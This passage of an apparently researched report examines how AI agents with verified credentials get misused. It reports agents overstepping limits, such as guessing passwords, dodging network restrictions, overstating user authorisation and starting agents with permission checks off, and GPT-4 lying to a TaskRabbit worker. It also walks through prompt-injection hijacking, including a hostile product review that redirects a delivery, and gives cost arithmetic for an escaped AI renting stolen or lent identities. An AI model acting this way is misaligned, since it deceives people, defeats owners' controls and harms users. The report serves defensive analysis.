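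The incident therefore shows what capable agents can do with stolen credentials, but it is little evidence of how often a customer's agent would try to use them. Attackers can also use agents to do this deliberately. Security Magazine describes a separate intrusion in 2026 in which attackers using an AI agent took cloud credentials from a compromised system. They used these to find another key in the victim's cloud secrets store, then used that key to reach a database and copy its contents. The whole attack took less than an hour.

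Agent credentials of the kind that websites and payment networks are introducing played almost no part in the Hugging Face attack. The agents mostly used tokens and infrastructure keys, and worked largely through interfaces made for programs, which Web Bot Auth doesn't cover. No signature helped to identify them, and tracing the 14 tokens would have led to 14 users who had nothing to do with the attack. The two companies linked the agents to the attack on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory in its own investigation.

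OpenAI's report doesn't mention the theft of a Web Bot Auth key, and OpenAI states that the incident didn't affect customer data or how its products worked. But such a key could be stolen in the same way if a service kept it where its own software could read it, as Artifactory did with its key. The damage could also be wider than in this incident, where the forged Artifactory tokens worked only on OpenAI's internal system. In August 2025 OpenAI appeared to sign all its ChatGPT agents' requests with one key. A thief who copied a key like that could pass for ChatGPT at every website that accepts it.

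## Taking over an agent that holds valid credentials

An attacker who uses prompt injection doesn't need the agent's key. The model receives web pages, emails and documents as text, just as it receives its user's instructions. If it follows an instruction hidden in one of those sources, the agent's own software signs the resulting request. The agent is then a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate authority on someone else's behalf.

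### How a hostile page redirects an order

Suppose Ms Okafor asks Brightcart's agent to buy the boots and send them to 12 Mill Lane. A thief has posted a review on the boots' product page.

1. The agent opens the page and reads the price, the description and the reviews. The thief's review claims that couriers no longer serve Mill Lane and that shopping agents should enter the local collection point, 90 Dock Road.
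2. The model treats this as delivery information and puts 90 Dock Road in the order.
3. Brightcart's software signs the finished order.
4. The shop checks the signature, which matches the order.
5. The shop charges Ms Okafor's card and sends the boots to Dock Road.

The shop can detect a change of address made after signing, but this time the address changed before Brightcart signed, so the signature is valid for the thief's version of the order. The other checks pass too, because the request names the right shop and arrives in time, the key is in Brightcart's directory, and nobody has used the nonce before. A key held in a security chip would have produced the same signature. Ms Okafor might have noticed the address if she had been asked to approve the cart.

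Agents with real credentials have made similar mistakes. Ganesan describes a 2025 case on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. A malicious bug report in a public project led an agent to read its user's private projects and publish their contents. The agent's token was genuine and covered every project the user could access.

### How often attacks succeed

Many of the attacks now on the web are weak. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a test collection mostly from injections that a deployed browser agent had encountered on live websites over the previous year. When they replayed a sample word for word against seven models, the attacks succeeded on 0.49% to 4% of tasks. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) tried hand-written attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in a browser, and none of 140 worked. But in a coding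 test on the same models, he hid hand-written attacks in skills, the packaged instructions that coding agents load, and they succeeded up to 100% of the time.

A determined attacker rewrites the text after each failure. Chen and colleagues automated this, allowing up to 64 attempts at each of 1,024 tasks. The success rate rose to 30.66% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65.23% against GPT-5.5 and at least 78% against the other five models. Many of these attacks only made the agent give a wrong answer. When the attacker aimed to change something, as in the boots order, the rates were 7.90% for Sonnet 5 and 28.52% for GPT-5.5.

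Those agents ran without extra safeguards, but Anthropic publishes results with and without them. The table combines figures from Anthropic's July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5 with those from the coding test in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September. Each cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success.

| Agent and task | Attempts | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
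|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, browser | 10 in each of 129 scenarios | 31.5%; 81 scenarios | 0.08%; 1 scenario |
| Opus 5, browser | the same | 3.70%; 11 scenarios | 0%; none |
| Opus 4.8, computer use | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 7.14%; 7 scenarios | 5.11%; 8 scenarios |
| Opus 5, computer use | the same | 0.54%; 1 scenario | 0.25%; 1 scenario |
| Fable 5.1, coding | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 9.26%; 31 scenarios | 2.05%; 18 scenarios |

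In the computer-use test, where the agent operates a desktop by looking at the screen and clicking, the attacking software practised on the test scenarios themselves. For the coding test, it practised on the same scenarios against older Claude models. The safeguards in both tests were probes that check what the agent reads for hidden instructions. The browser test added a second program that blocks dangerous actions.

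The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported Opus 5's zero successful attacks in the browser alongside OpenAI's admission the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The zero is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic explained in September that its browser attacks came from tests on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so attacks developed directly against Opus 5 might do better. By the statistical method that Saban uses, zero successes in 129 scenarios is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.8%.

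Other researchers have found that defences fail once the attacker adapts to them. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), adaptive attacks compromised a browser agent and a computer-use agent about 92% of the time, averaged over the defences tested. With one defence, SnapGuard, fixed attacks compromised the browser agent 15.9% of the time, but adaptive attacks did so 80.6% of the time. People also keep finding weaknesses in real products. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) reported that four research teams broke AI agents within ten days in July. Their targets included Anthropic's Chrome extension.

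Companies' resistance to prompt injection is hard to compare because they publish different amounts of data. When VentureBeat compared safety documents for models current in the spring of 2026, Anthropic gave injection results for four kinds of agent, OpenAI for one and Google for none. The closest thing to a common test is the security firm Gray Swan's, which replays attacks that people devised in public competitions. Within 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded against Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in 1.0% of cases overall and 4.1% in computer use. The overall rate was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% for most others. Anthropic published these figures, and its models ran with its standard filters for dangerous content, while the others may or may not have had extra safeguards.

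Hijacking success rates have fallen quickly in some settings. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in computer use had a 78.6% chance of success by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards. The equivalent for Opus 5 in July was one scenario in 14, about 7%. But a newer or more capable model isn't always harder to hijack. In the September coding test, attacks succeeded much more often against Fable 5.1 than against the older Sonnet 5, whose rate was 0.3%. The measured rate for the same model can also differ between reports. Opus 5's coding rate was 0.56% in the July report and 2.68% in the September one, so small differences between published rates mean little.

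### What repeated attempts add

A low rate per attempt is little comfort if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 1% and 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, so the formula's result can be too high or too low. The first row below uses older figures from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

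| Agent and test | Rate for one attempt | Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's test | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% |
| Sonnet 5, Chen and colleagues | 2.05% | 64 | 73% | 31% |
| GPT-5.5, Chen and colleagues | 0.49% | 64 | 27% | 65% |

The prediction is usually too high because some situations are much easier to attack than others. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts on Opus 5 in computer use succeeded, all in one scenario. The 2,600 attempts in the other 13 scenarios all failed.

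Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes attack tools that find one trick, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, and reword it thousands of times. One tool changed capital letters to pass a check meant to force variety. An agent that ignores the trick once will probably ignore most of the rewordings.

The opposite happened with GPT-5.5. The original attacks almost never worked on it, but the attacker learned from each failure, so later attempts were much more likely to succeed than the first.

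Outside a laboratory, an attacker often can't see why an attempt failed, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. But a single text can reach many agents. If the thief's review stays up for a month, every shopping agent that opens the page reads it. Agents that run on the same model will tend to either all resist the text or all follow it, so the thief may get no boots or several hundred pairs.

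### Whether a rogue AI would hijack other agents

To attempt this, a rogue AI needs only a place to post text that other agents will read, because the hijacked agent supplies the credential. Current models can already write the attacks. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V3.1 wrote the revised injections, and Opus 4.7 also worked out why each attempt had failed. The AI systems they hijacked included models from the same companies. However, the researchers chose the goals, reset the target after every failure and showed the attacker what the target had done. The experiment is evidence of ability, but it doesn't show that a model would try this without being told to.

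A rogue AI is more likely to want computing power, money or further access than consumer goods. Coding agents are good targets because they often hold keys to code repositories and cloud accounts. Ganesan describes a 2026 attack, known as Comment and Control, in which a specially written title on a proposed code change hijacked several coding agents and made them leak secrets belonging to the projects they were working on. A rogue AI that obtained a cloud key this way could keep using it after the hijacked agent had stopped.

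The main drawback of hijacking an agent is that the attacker has to wait for a suitable one to read the text, and can then do only what that agent is allowed to do. Exposed tokens work immediately, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face used them. Hijacking would be more attractive to a rogue AI that couldn't find a working token or open an account.

This could also happen inside a company that runs several agents. A scheduling agent with no access to payments might persuade a payments agent to send money, with both agents using their own valid credentials. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a system called SEAgent that treats this as a confused-deputy problem. SEAgent records what each agent asks of other agents and tools, so that it can apply its rules to the whole chain of requests and not just the last one.

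### Agents that overstep without an attacker

An agent may misuse valid credentials even when nobody has hijacked it. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Opus 5 and found that an early version had guessed passwords after a service accidentally logged it out. Anthropic also found attempts to get around network restrictions.

Anthropic found similar behaviour in Claude Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions. The model sometimes worked around a broken permission check, in some cases by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, it started additional agents with their permission checks switched off. Anthropic counted such cases in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored and judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing a separate goal. At that rate, a company that generated a million outputs a day could still see up to 100 cases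 daily. If one of those agents used its owner's credentials, its requests would appear legitimate to the service receiving them.

Milder overstepping is much more common. Rashidi cites a study in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions in up to 17.1% of cases. None of the access-control research in his survey addresses this.

### Limiting the damage, and what it costs

One defense is to filter what the agent reads, but this can make the agent much less useful, because a filter that discards a suspicious email also discards the information the agent needed from it. Under one attack that Help Net Security describes, an agent protected by a filter called PromptGuard finished only 16.19% of its users' tasks. Filters also raise false alarms. In tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra, the general-purpose model that spotted injections best, wrongly flagged about 14% of clean pages.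 A small detector trained for the job raised false alarms on between 1.35% and 7.40% of pages.

An agent may also follow an injection that it can recognize as an attack. In about three-quarters of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had identified it as an attack when the researchers asked it separately.

Another response is to train the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. Researchers trained a small model this way with a system called PIPETTE, and it completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before the training, 64.95% against 61.86%. Attackers who made around 250 attempts still succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks chosen because they were easy to attack.

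Developers can also keep credentials outside the agent, as 1Password's design does. MiniScope, which Zhou and Zhang describe, uses an intermediary that makes requests on the agent's behalf. A hijacked agent then has no key to leak, which would have made Comment and Control less damaging. It can still request harmful actions that its permissions allow, so the boots would still go to Dock Road. The drawback is mostly the extra engineering work, because many services accept only older kinds of credential. Ganesan cites a survey of 5,205 open-source connectors for agents, in which 53% relied on fixed keys or tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth.

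Narrower permissions do more to contain a hijacked agent. If the GitHub agent's token had covered only the public project, the agent couldn't have published anything private. Brightcart could let its agent send goods only to addresses already on the customer's account. The thief's review would then fail, but Ms Okafor would have to add her sister's address before the agent could send boots there. In a test that Rashidi reports, software that checked each action against a strict policy before allowing it cut attackers' success from 74.6% to zero, provided that nobody compromised the software itself.

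Strict permissions are hard to write in advance. Zhou and Zhang point out that a user usually states a goal and the agent works out the steps as it goes, so nobody knows at the start exactly what access it will need. An agent with too few permissions has to stop halfway and ask for more, while one with too many gives a hijacker access that the task doesn't require. Listing forbidden actions instead of permitted ones is easier but unreliable. One study in Rashidi's survey examined 1,709 lists of forbidden commands and found that between 69.0% and 98.6% were vulnerable, depending on the kind of bypass.

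Requiring a person to approve each action covers cases that no one foresaw. The approval has to apply to the exact action, or a hijacked agent could get approval for one order and send another. In SUDP, a scheme that Zhou and Zhang describe, the user approves a standard description of the action, and a separate program that holds the credentials carries out only that action.

Approval requests take up the user's time. Rashidi recounts that researchers who reviewed 290 public reports of misuse by agents found that users often had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted access to their files and having it stop constantly for approval. An agent that needs 50 approvals to complete a job saves little work. Some systems therefore let users set standing rules for routine actions and ask only about the rest. Brightcart could ask Ms Okafor to confirm an order only when the delivery address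 is new. That would have given her a chance to stop the order to Dock Road, and she would have to answer one extra question whenever she sends a present to a new address.

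## Renting or buying a verified identity

A rogue agent that can't pass an enrolment check can pay a real person or registered company that has passed one for the use of an account, a signing key or a platform. Unlike an attacker who hijacks someone else's agent, a renter can start at any time and chooses every request.

Suppose Mr Hale owns a small delivery company with genuine papers. He registers it as the operator of a shopping agent and, for a monthly fee, signs whatever requests a stranger's agent sends him. If that agent orders boots with a stolen card number, the shop sees a valid signature from a real company. A security chip doesn't help, because Mr Hale owns the chip and signs willingly. The issuer identified him correctly, so the shop's protection depends on whether the issuer can spot a customer who means to lend his credential, and on how much Mr Hale would lose if caught.

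Agent credentials are too new for there to be much record of people renting or selling them. The best evidence comes from the older trades in code-signing certificates and remote workers' identities.

### Certificates for signing malware

Windows shows fewer warnings for a program signed by a known publisher. To sign it, the publisher needs a certificate from a certificate authority, a company that checks the publisher's identity and vouches for its public key. Malware authors want to sign their programs this way without giving their names.

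In the early cases, attackers mostly stole verified identities. *Certified Malware* (Kim, Kwon and Dumitras, 2017) identified 189 pieces of malware with correct signatures, made with 111 certificates. Legitimate publishers had probably lost control of the keys to 72 of these certificates. Another 27 had been issued to people who deceived the certificate authority, 22 by impersonating a real company or person and five by using a shell company.

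*Issued for Abuse* (Kozák, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) reports that by 2017 buying code-signing certificates had become more common than stealing them. The researchers collected 14,221 correctly signed malware samples, which carried 1,163 certificates, and followed four sellers on underground forums. About 60% of the certificates whose first misuse they could date had signed malware within a month of issue. Thieves would presumably steal certificates of all ages, so the researchers took this early misuse as a sign that criminals were getting new ones directly from the certificate authorities.

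An ordinary certificate cost between $350 and $500. An Extended Validation certificate, which requires stricter vetting, cost between $1,600 and $3,000 and came with a hardware token that the seller had to post. One online shop sold 41 ordinary certificates in 104 days for $16,150, and often sold out within a day. Five certificates that probably came from this shop named young British companies, most of them outside the software business. The researchers couldn't tell whether somebody had set up these companies to get the certificates or used the names of real ones.

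Certificates with an established reputation were also for sale. Windows warns about a signed program from an unfamiliar publisher until enough people have installed that publisher's software. One seller charged $800 for a certificate that already had this reputation, instead of $400, and the online shop estimated that building it took 2,000 to 3,000 installations of harmless programs. If a directory admits agents after a period of well-behaved traffic, sellers could build up that record and sell the identity in the same way.

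More recent data also show a large role for fraudulent enrolment. *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 3.2 million signed malicious files. Among the certificates from public authorities that had been used to sign malware, it established how criminals had obtained 536. They had used a stolen key in 238 cases and a stolen or invented identity in 298. The researchers relied mainly on the reasons that authorities gave when cancelling certificates. More than 11,000 other certificates had no usable reason, so the split may be different among those.

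Microsoft had less abuse in that study than its market share would suggest, but the data ended in 2024. From at least May 2025, a group that Microsoft calls Fox Tempest sold signatures made through Microsoft's signing service. Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) reports that the group set up hundreds of cloud accounts and subscriptions and created more than 1,000 certificates, each valid for 72 hours. The service checks applicants' identities, so Microsoft considers it very likely that the group used stolen American and Canadian identities. Customers paid between $5,000 and $9,000, uploaded their malware and got it back signed. One customer disguised its malware as a Microsoft Teams installer and in some cases later deployed ransomware.

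Kozák and colleagues looked for signing services of this kind in 2017 and found none. Such a service would suit a rogue agent well, because the agent could send each request to the seller and get it back signed without holding a key. Fox Tempest's certificates lasted only 72 hours, but it kept obtaining new ones.

### Remote workers with borrowed identities

North Korean programmers have used other people's identities to get remote jobs at American companies, and their pay helps fund the country's weapons programmes. An employer may check a new employee much more thoroughly than a website checks an agent's operator, but people in the United States helped the programmers pass those checks.

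The US Justice Department's *Three sentenced for facilitating computer access in North Korean sanctions evasion scheme* describes three Americans, Alexander Travis, Jason Salazar and Audricus Phagnasay, who lent their own identities to workers abroad applying for jobs. They helped the workers pass video interviews, drug tests and fingerprinting. Travis and Salazar took drug tests in person, according to an earlier Justice Department announcement. Each also received the employer's laptop at home and installed software that let the worker control it from abroad, so that the work seemed to come from an American address.

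A fingerprint check would hinder someone who has only a stolen passport number, but it wouldn't stop an owner from lending his identity, because he can provide the fingerprints himself. A proof-of-human credential based on an iris scan has the same weakness.

Larger schemes relied mostly on stolen identities. Oleksandr Didenko ran a website where workers could buy or rent them, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*. Christina Chapman hosted laptops in Arizona, as Tsui reports in *Arizona woman sentenced in North Korean tech-worker scheme*. Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang ran a similar operation, described in the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*.

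| Helpers | Identities used | Companies deceived | Money obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travis, Salazar and Phagnasay | their own | number not published | about $1.28 million |
| Didenko | up to 871, including stolen ones | 40 | hundreds of thousands of dollars |
| Chapman | 68 stolen | more than 300 | more than $17 million |
| Wang and Wang | at least 80 stolen | more than 100 | more than $5 million |

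A registered company can also act as the front. Erick Prince's firm, Taggcar, supplied supposedly "certified" workers to American companies. According to the Justice Department, Prince knew the workers were abroad and using false or stolen identities, and he earned more than $89,000. A firm like his could enrol as an agent operator and then vouch for users it knew had false identities.

### What an AI could do for itself

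The customers in all these cases were people. In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published RepliBench, which tests whether a model can obtain money and computing power, copy itself and keep running. The five models tested could rent cloud servers but struggled with the identity checks that financial services run on new customers. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was more likely than not to succeed within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and in nine of the 20 on the hardest versions.

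The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, reported a success rate of about 60% on its self-replication tests in 2025, up from 5% in 2023. Both publications are older than the models that attacked Hugging Face, so current models may well do better. However, even the agents in that attack apparently never managed to open accounts there.

An agent that can't pass a check could ask a person to pass it instead. In a 2023 test by METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, GPT-4 asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the CAPTCHA. OpenAI described the exchange in its report on GPT-4. The test is weak evidence that an agent could hire people unaided, because researchers helped GPT-4 use the website.

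Buying a credential may take less persuasion than that. The certificate shop that Kozák and colleagues watched took digital currency through an automated payment service, so an agent with a funded wallet might have bought an ordinary certificate without speaking to anyone. Fox Tempest's customers filled in an online form and waited in a queue. Either seller could have sold to an AI without knowing it.

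Physical objects would be a bigger obstacle. Somebody has to receive a hardware token by post and plug it in, and a hosted laptop needs a home with an internet connection. An agent could pay a helper for this too, but the helper might take the money and disappear, and an agent in hiding would struggle to report the theft to the police.

### What a rented identity costs

The people who hosted laptops for North Korean workers often did it for little money. Didenko paid his American hosts $100 a month, The Record reports. 38 North's *North Korean programmers used a hosted laptop to freelance online, says FBI* (2026) describes a freelancer who let someone else work through his or her account for $100 a month per laptop, plus a commission. Travis, Salazar and Phagnasay together received at least $59,347, less than 5% of the salaries.

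An agent that pays a price *P* for an identity that lasts *L* days has to earn at least *P*/*L* a day to replace it. The prices are known, but there are no good figures for how long a rented agent credential would last before a ban. Data on code signing can serve as a rough substitute. Zhao and colleagues found that malware signed under a stolen identity went about 25 days, on average, from signing to first detection. A ban could take much longer, since certificate authorities had cancelled only 17.56% of the certificates that signed malware. It could also come within hours if the agent misbehaved on a website that monitors for abuse.

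The closest figure for an escaped agent's earnings is the $1.28 million that the three lent identities brought in over about 38 months. If all three were in use throughout and earned equal shares, each made about $370 a day. Skilled people did that work, and nobody knows what an escaped agent could earn, so the table also shows one-tenth of that rate.

| Identity | Price | Assumed life | Earnings needed per day | Days to earn the price at $370 a day | At $37 a day |
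|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| freelance account on a hosted laptop | $100 | 30 days | $3 | less than 1 | 3 |
| ordinary certificate (2017) | $400 | 25 days | $16 | 1 | 11 |
| Extended Validation certificate (2017) | $2,500 | 25 days | $100 | 7 | 68 |
| Fox Tempest's cheapest plan (2026) | $5,000 | 3 days | $1,667 | 14 | 135 |

These figures rest on several further assumptions:

- An agent credential would cost about as much as a code-signing certificate or a hosted laptop.
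- The laptop lasts for the month the agent has paid for, and the commission is zero.
- The 2017 prices still hold, without inflation.
- Fox Tempest's cheapest plan bought only one certificate. If it bought more, the cost per day would be lower.
- The agent has no other costs, such as the server it runs on.

Under these assumptions, an agent earning $370 a day could keep replacing any of the identities except Fox Tempest's. At $37 a day, it could afford only the laptop and the ordinary certificate. The agent would also need money upfront, because a new employee usually waits weeks for the first salary.

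The last row probably understates the value for money that Fox Tempest's customers got from short-lived certificates. A program signed and timestamped before its certificate expires can stay valid afterward, so a malware author needs the certificate only once. An agent has to sign new requests every day, so a three-day credential would give it only three days of access.

An agent that steals money doesn't have to earn the price of a verified identity, and a criminal who runs an agent can pay it from other income. Microsoft links Fox Tempest to ransomware groups with proceeds in the millions, so $9,000 would be a small expense for them.

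### Deposits, legal liability and limits per identity

An issuer can try to make lending more expensive, and stricter enrolment seems to do this. The shop that sold ordinary certificates for $350 to $500 charged $2,500 for Extended Validation certificates, which have stricter enrolment, although part of the difference presumably paid for the token and its delivery. Higher official fees may achieve much less. Zhao and colleagues compared the ten largest authorities and found no significant relationship between what an authority charged and how many of its certificates criminals had abused. With only ten authorities, though, they could easily have missed a modest effect.

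Legal liability can cost a lender far more than the rent brings in. Phagnasay received at least $3,450, and the court ordered him to forfeit $681,926. Counting only money, and assuming he could pay the full amount, he should have expected a loss if his chance of being caught was above about 0.5%. Travis received at least $51,397 and had to forfeit $193,265, so his threshold was about 27%, before counting his 12 months in prison. Chapman was sentenced to 102 months, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme*.

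The risk of being caught has grown. In June 2025 the Justice Department announced searches of 29 known or suspected laptop farms in 16 states, and its *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* counts eight sentencings of American laptop hosts within five months. But the courts sentenced Travis, Salazar and Phagnasay more than three years after their scheme ended, and someone offered easy money today may not think that far ahead. The announcements also don't show that fewer people now agree to lend their identities. Punishing the holder can't work when the identity is stolen, because its real owner never agreed to lend it.

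A limit per identity forces an attacker to find more identities. Under the ticket shop's limit of four tickets per person, one rented identity would be of little use to a tout, but a broker like Didenko could have supplied up to 871. An issuer also has to notice when an applicant returns under a slightly different name. Zhao and colleagues found that about 27% of the certificate holders in their data had several certificates. Some had changed the wording of a company name or swapped letters that look alike, such as a capital I for a small l. Comparing company registration numbers would catch these tricks, but not an applicant who set up a new company each time.

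Deposits have the least evidence, since none of these certificate studies or court cases tested one. The arithmetic is promising, though. If an agent lost a $1,000 deposit along with its ordinary certificate after 25 days, its cost would rise from $16 to $56 a day, more than the slower earner in the table could afford. Honest developers would get their deposits back, but a student with a hobby project might not have $1,000 to set aside.

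Microsoft's action against Fox Tempest in May 2026 is the clearest sign that an issuer can disrupt the trade. Microsoft took down about 1,000 accounts and then saw far fewer of the group's certificates, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Takes Down Fox Tempest for Providing Ransomware-Enabling Signing Tool*. The seller also refused to sell any more to Microsoft's investigators. But Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026) reports that the group tried to move its customers to another signing service. Zhao and colleagues found that other abusers deliberately apply to certificate authorities in countries with lax identity checks. A shop that accepts agent credentials from ten issuers would therefore be exposed to abusers who get theirs from the issuer with the weakest checks.

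## Caller authentication and signed robocalls

The American telephone network is the closest thing to a large trial of agent credentials, because its carriers have had to sign calls since 2021 and many unwanted calls are automated. Robocallers, who dial by machine or play recorded messages, could once display any number, such as that of the victim's bank. Carriers in the United States and Canada adopted a signing system called STIR/SHAKEN to stop this spoofing. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) gave many small carriers until 2022 or 2023 to comply.

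### How a carrier signs a call

Suppose a dentist phones a patient. The dentist's carrier creates a short token containing the carrier's name, the dentist's number and one of three letters that shows how much the carrier knows about the caller. The industry calls these letters attestation levels, and the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposed rules published in May, explains them. The carrier signs the token and attaches it, with the address of its public key, to the message that sets up the call. The patient's carrier fetches the key and checks the signature. It can use the result to help decide whether to block the call or label it as spam.

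| Level | What the carrier claims | In the dentist's case |
|---|---|---|
| A | it put the call onto the network, can identify its customer and has verified the customer's link to the number | the carrier gave the dentist the number |
| B | it put the call onto the network and can identify its customer, but hasn't verified the link to the number | the dentist got the number from another carrier |
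| C | it can't make either of the other claims, usually because it has no relationship with the caller | the call came in from a foreign network |

An A therefore means only that the number is genuine, so a fraudster who calls from a number his carrier gave him can properly get one. The signature also proves only which carrier signed. *Spoofing Against Spoofing* (2023), which proposes a different method of checking callers, points out that everything the token claims about the caller depends on the carrier's word. A website is in a similar position when Browserbase signs a request from a browser that a customer's agent controls.

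To sign calls, a carrier needs a certificate from one of 11 approved certification authorities. It must first get a token from the industry's governing body, the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA). Under the early 2026 policy, a carrier needed a company code, a revenue form filed with the FCC and an entry in the FCC's registry of carriers to get a token. The FCC objects that none of these steps establishes whether the applicant is a legitimate business. STI-GA (2026) reports that the smallest carriers pay $450 a year and that more than 1,900 carriers were authorised at the end of 2025.

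Signatures travel only over internet-based phone networks. If a call passes through an older circuit, the token is lost and the call arrives unsigned, even if the carriers at both ends have modern equipment. A carrier further along can sign the call again, but it doesn't know the caller, so it can properly claim only level C. *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* (2025) describes a workaround in which the first carrier sends the token separately over the internet and the last carrier matches it to the call.

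### Results since 2021

In the first years of call signing, most signatures did not reach the receiving end. According to figures cited in *Spoofing Against Spoofing*, carriers signed nearly 70% of the internet calls they sent out, but only 15% to 24% of calls arrived with a valid signature.

The later figures come from companies with a commercial interest in call authentication. TransNexus, which makes STIR/SHAKEN software, counts the calls that reach its customers. The share of those calls that arrived signed fell from 49% in October 2024 to 38% in September 2025, according to TransNexus figures quoted by the FCC. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports that the share then recovered to 54.8%, the highest yet.

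Small carriers account for much of the shortfall. TNS (2026), which sells robocall detection to carriers, found that 85% of calls between the seven largest carriers were signed in 2025, compared with 17.5% of calls between smaller ones. Robocallers had already moved away from the large carriers. TNS's *Mind the STIR/SHAKEN Gap* (2023) reported that those seven originated 2% of unwanted robocalls in the first half of 2023, down from 8% a year earlier.

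Many robocalls also arrive with valid signatures. The first two columns of figures below are TransNexus data for August 2026, and the last column is their product.

| Level | Share of all arriving calls | Robocalls among calls at this level | Robocalls per 10,000 arriving calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | 1.6% | 54 |
| B | 5.7% | 3.8% | 22 |
| C | 8.0% | 7.8% | 62 |

The three shares add up to 47.5%, and TransNexus doesn't explain why this is less than its total of 54.8%. The levels are still somewhat informative, since a call marked C was about five times as likely to be a robocall as one marked A. But a carrier that trusted all calls marked A would have let through almost as many robocalls as one that trusted all calls marked C, because many more calls are marked A.

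The worst carriers have given most of their calls the highest level, A. Each month TransNexus lists the ten carriers with the largest share of robocalls among the calls they sign. In June 2025 these ten marked 94.5% of their calls A, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from June 2025* (2025). By August 2026 the figure was 71%, though the ten may not have been the same companies. Most of their other calls carried a C, and 69% of the C calls were robocalls. The telecoms company ZipDX has offered the FCC one explanation for the C ratings, that some carriers deliberately mark calls lower than they should so that the calls attract less scrutiny.

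Bankers' groups examined 12,900 calls that spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare companies. More than half carried an A or B attestation. An A on such a call is false, because the number belongs to someone else.

Complaints about unwanted calls have still fallen. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency that runs the national Do Not Call list, received about five million in fiscal year 2021. The 2025 total was 2.6 million, according to Orrick's *FTC reports to Congress on National Do Not Call Registry* (2026). That is about 48% lower than in 2021 but higher than in 2024.

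It is hard to say how much of this is due to signing. Complaints about robocalls peaked in fiscal 2017, so they were already below the peak when carriers had to start signing. The number of robocalls rose after the mandate, to an estimated 5.5 billion in October 2022. Carriers also began blocking millions of calls a day, and people don't complain about calls they never receive. Bercu (2025), testifying to Congress for the industry, credited signing with a reduction in large-scale spoofing campaigns. Nassar (2026), in *Robocalls*, cites research concluding that signing failed to reduce the volume of robocalls because it can't fully authenticate foreign calls or calls that cross old circuits, and robocallers adapted to this. Both could be right, since robocallers who can no longer spoof numbers can rent real ones.

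### Why bad calls had valid signatures

The technical standard leaves each carrier to decide what counts as a customer's right to use a number. In 2024 the FCC found that a carrier called Lingo Telecom had given A-level attestations to 3,978 spoofed robocalls that played an AI imitation of President Biden's voice. Lingo hadn't checked the numbers and had relied on the customer's general assurance that it would use only numbers it was entitled to. Lingo's false attestations carried cryptographically valid signatures.

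Carriers have little reason to vet their customers more closely, because they earn more when they carry more calls. One company that sells caller-identity services told the FCC that this makes carriers unfit to do the vetting. The company has an interest in saying so, but carriers do have this incentive, and so does a company that rents out browsers to agents.

Resale adds another gap, because a carrier's customer may be a smaller phone company that resells the service, sometimes through several more resellers. Robocallers can hide behind these resellers, since the carrier can truthfully claim to know its customer while knowing nothing about the person placing the call.

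Until September 2025, a carrier could also have another company sign its calls with that company's certificate. The signature then named a firm that might never have dealt with the caller, and any bad reputation went to the wrong company. TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025* reports that in about 1,000 traces by the Industry Traceback Group, which traces suspected illegal calls to their source, a carrier further along the route had marked the call A or B. Only the carrier where the call started may do that. In some cases, the company that signed hadn't handled the call.

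Robocallers also stole access. About 45 traces led to spoofed calls marked A that came from a hacked calling platform. The platform's carrier may have known its customer well. Hacking the platform is like taking over an AI agent that holds valid credentials.

### What the regulator tried

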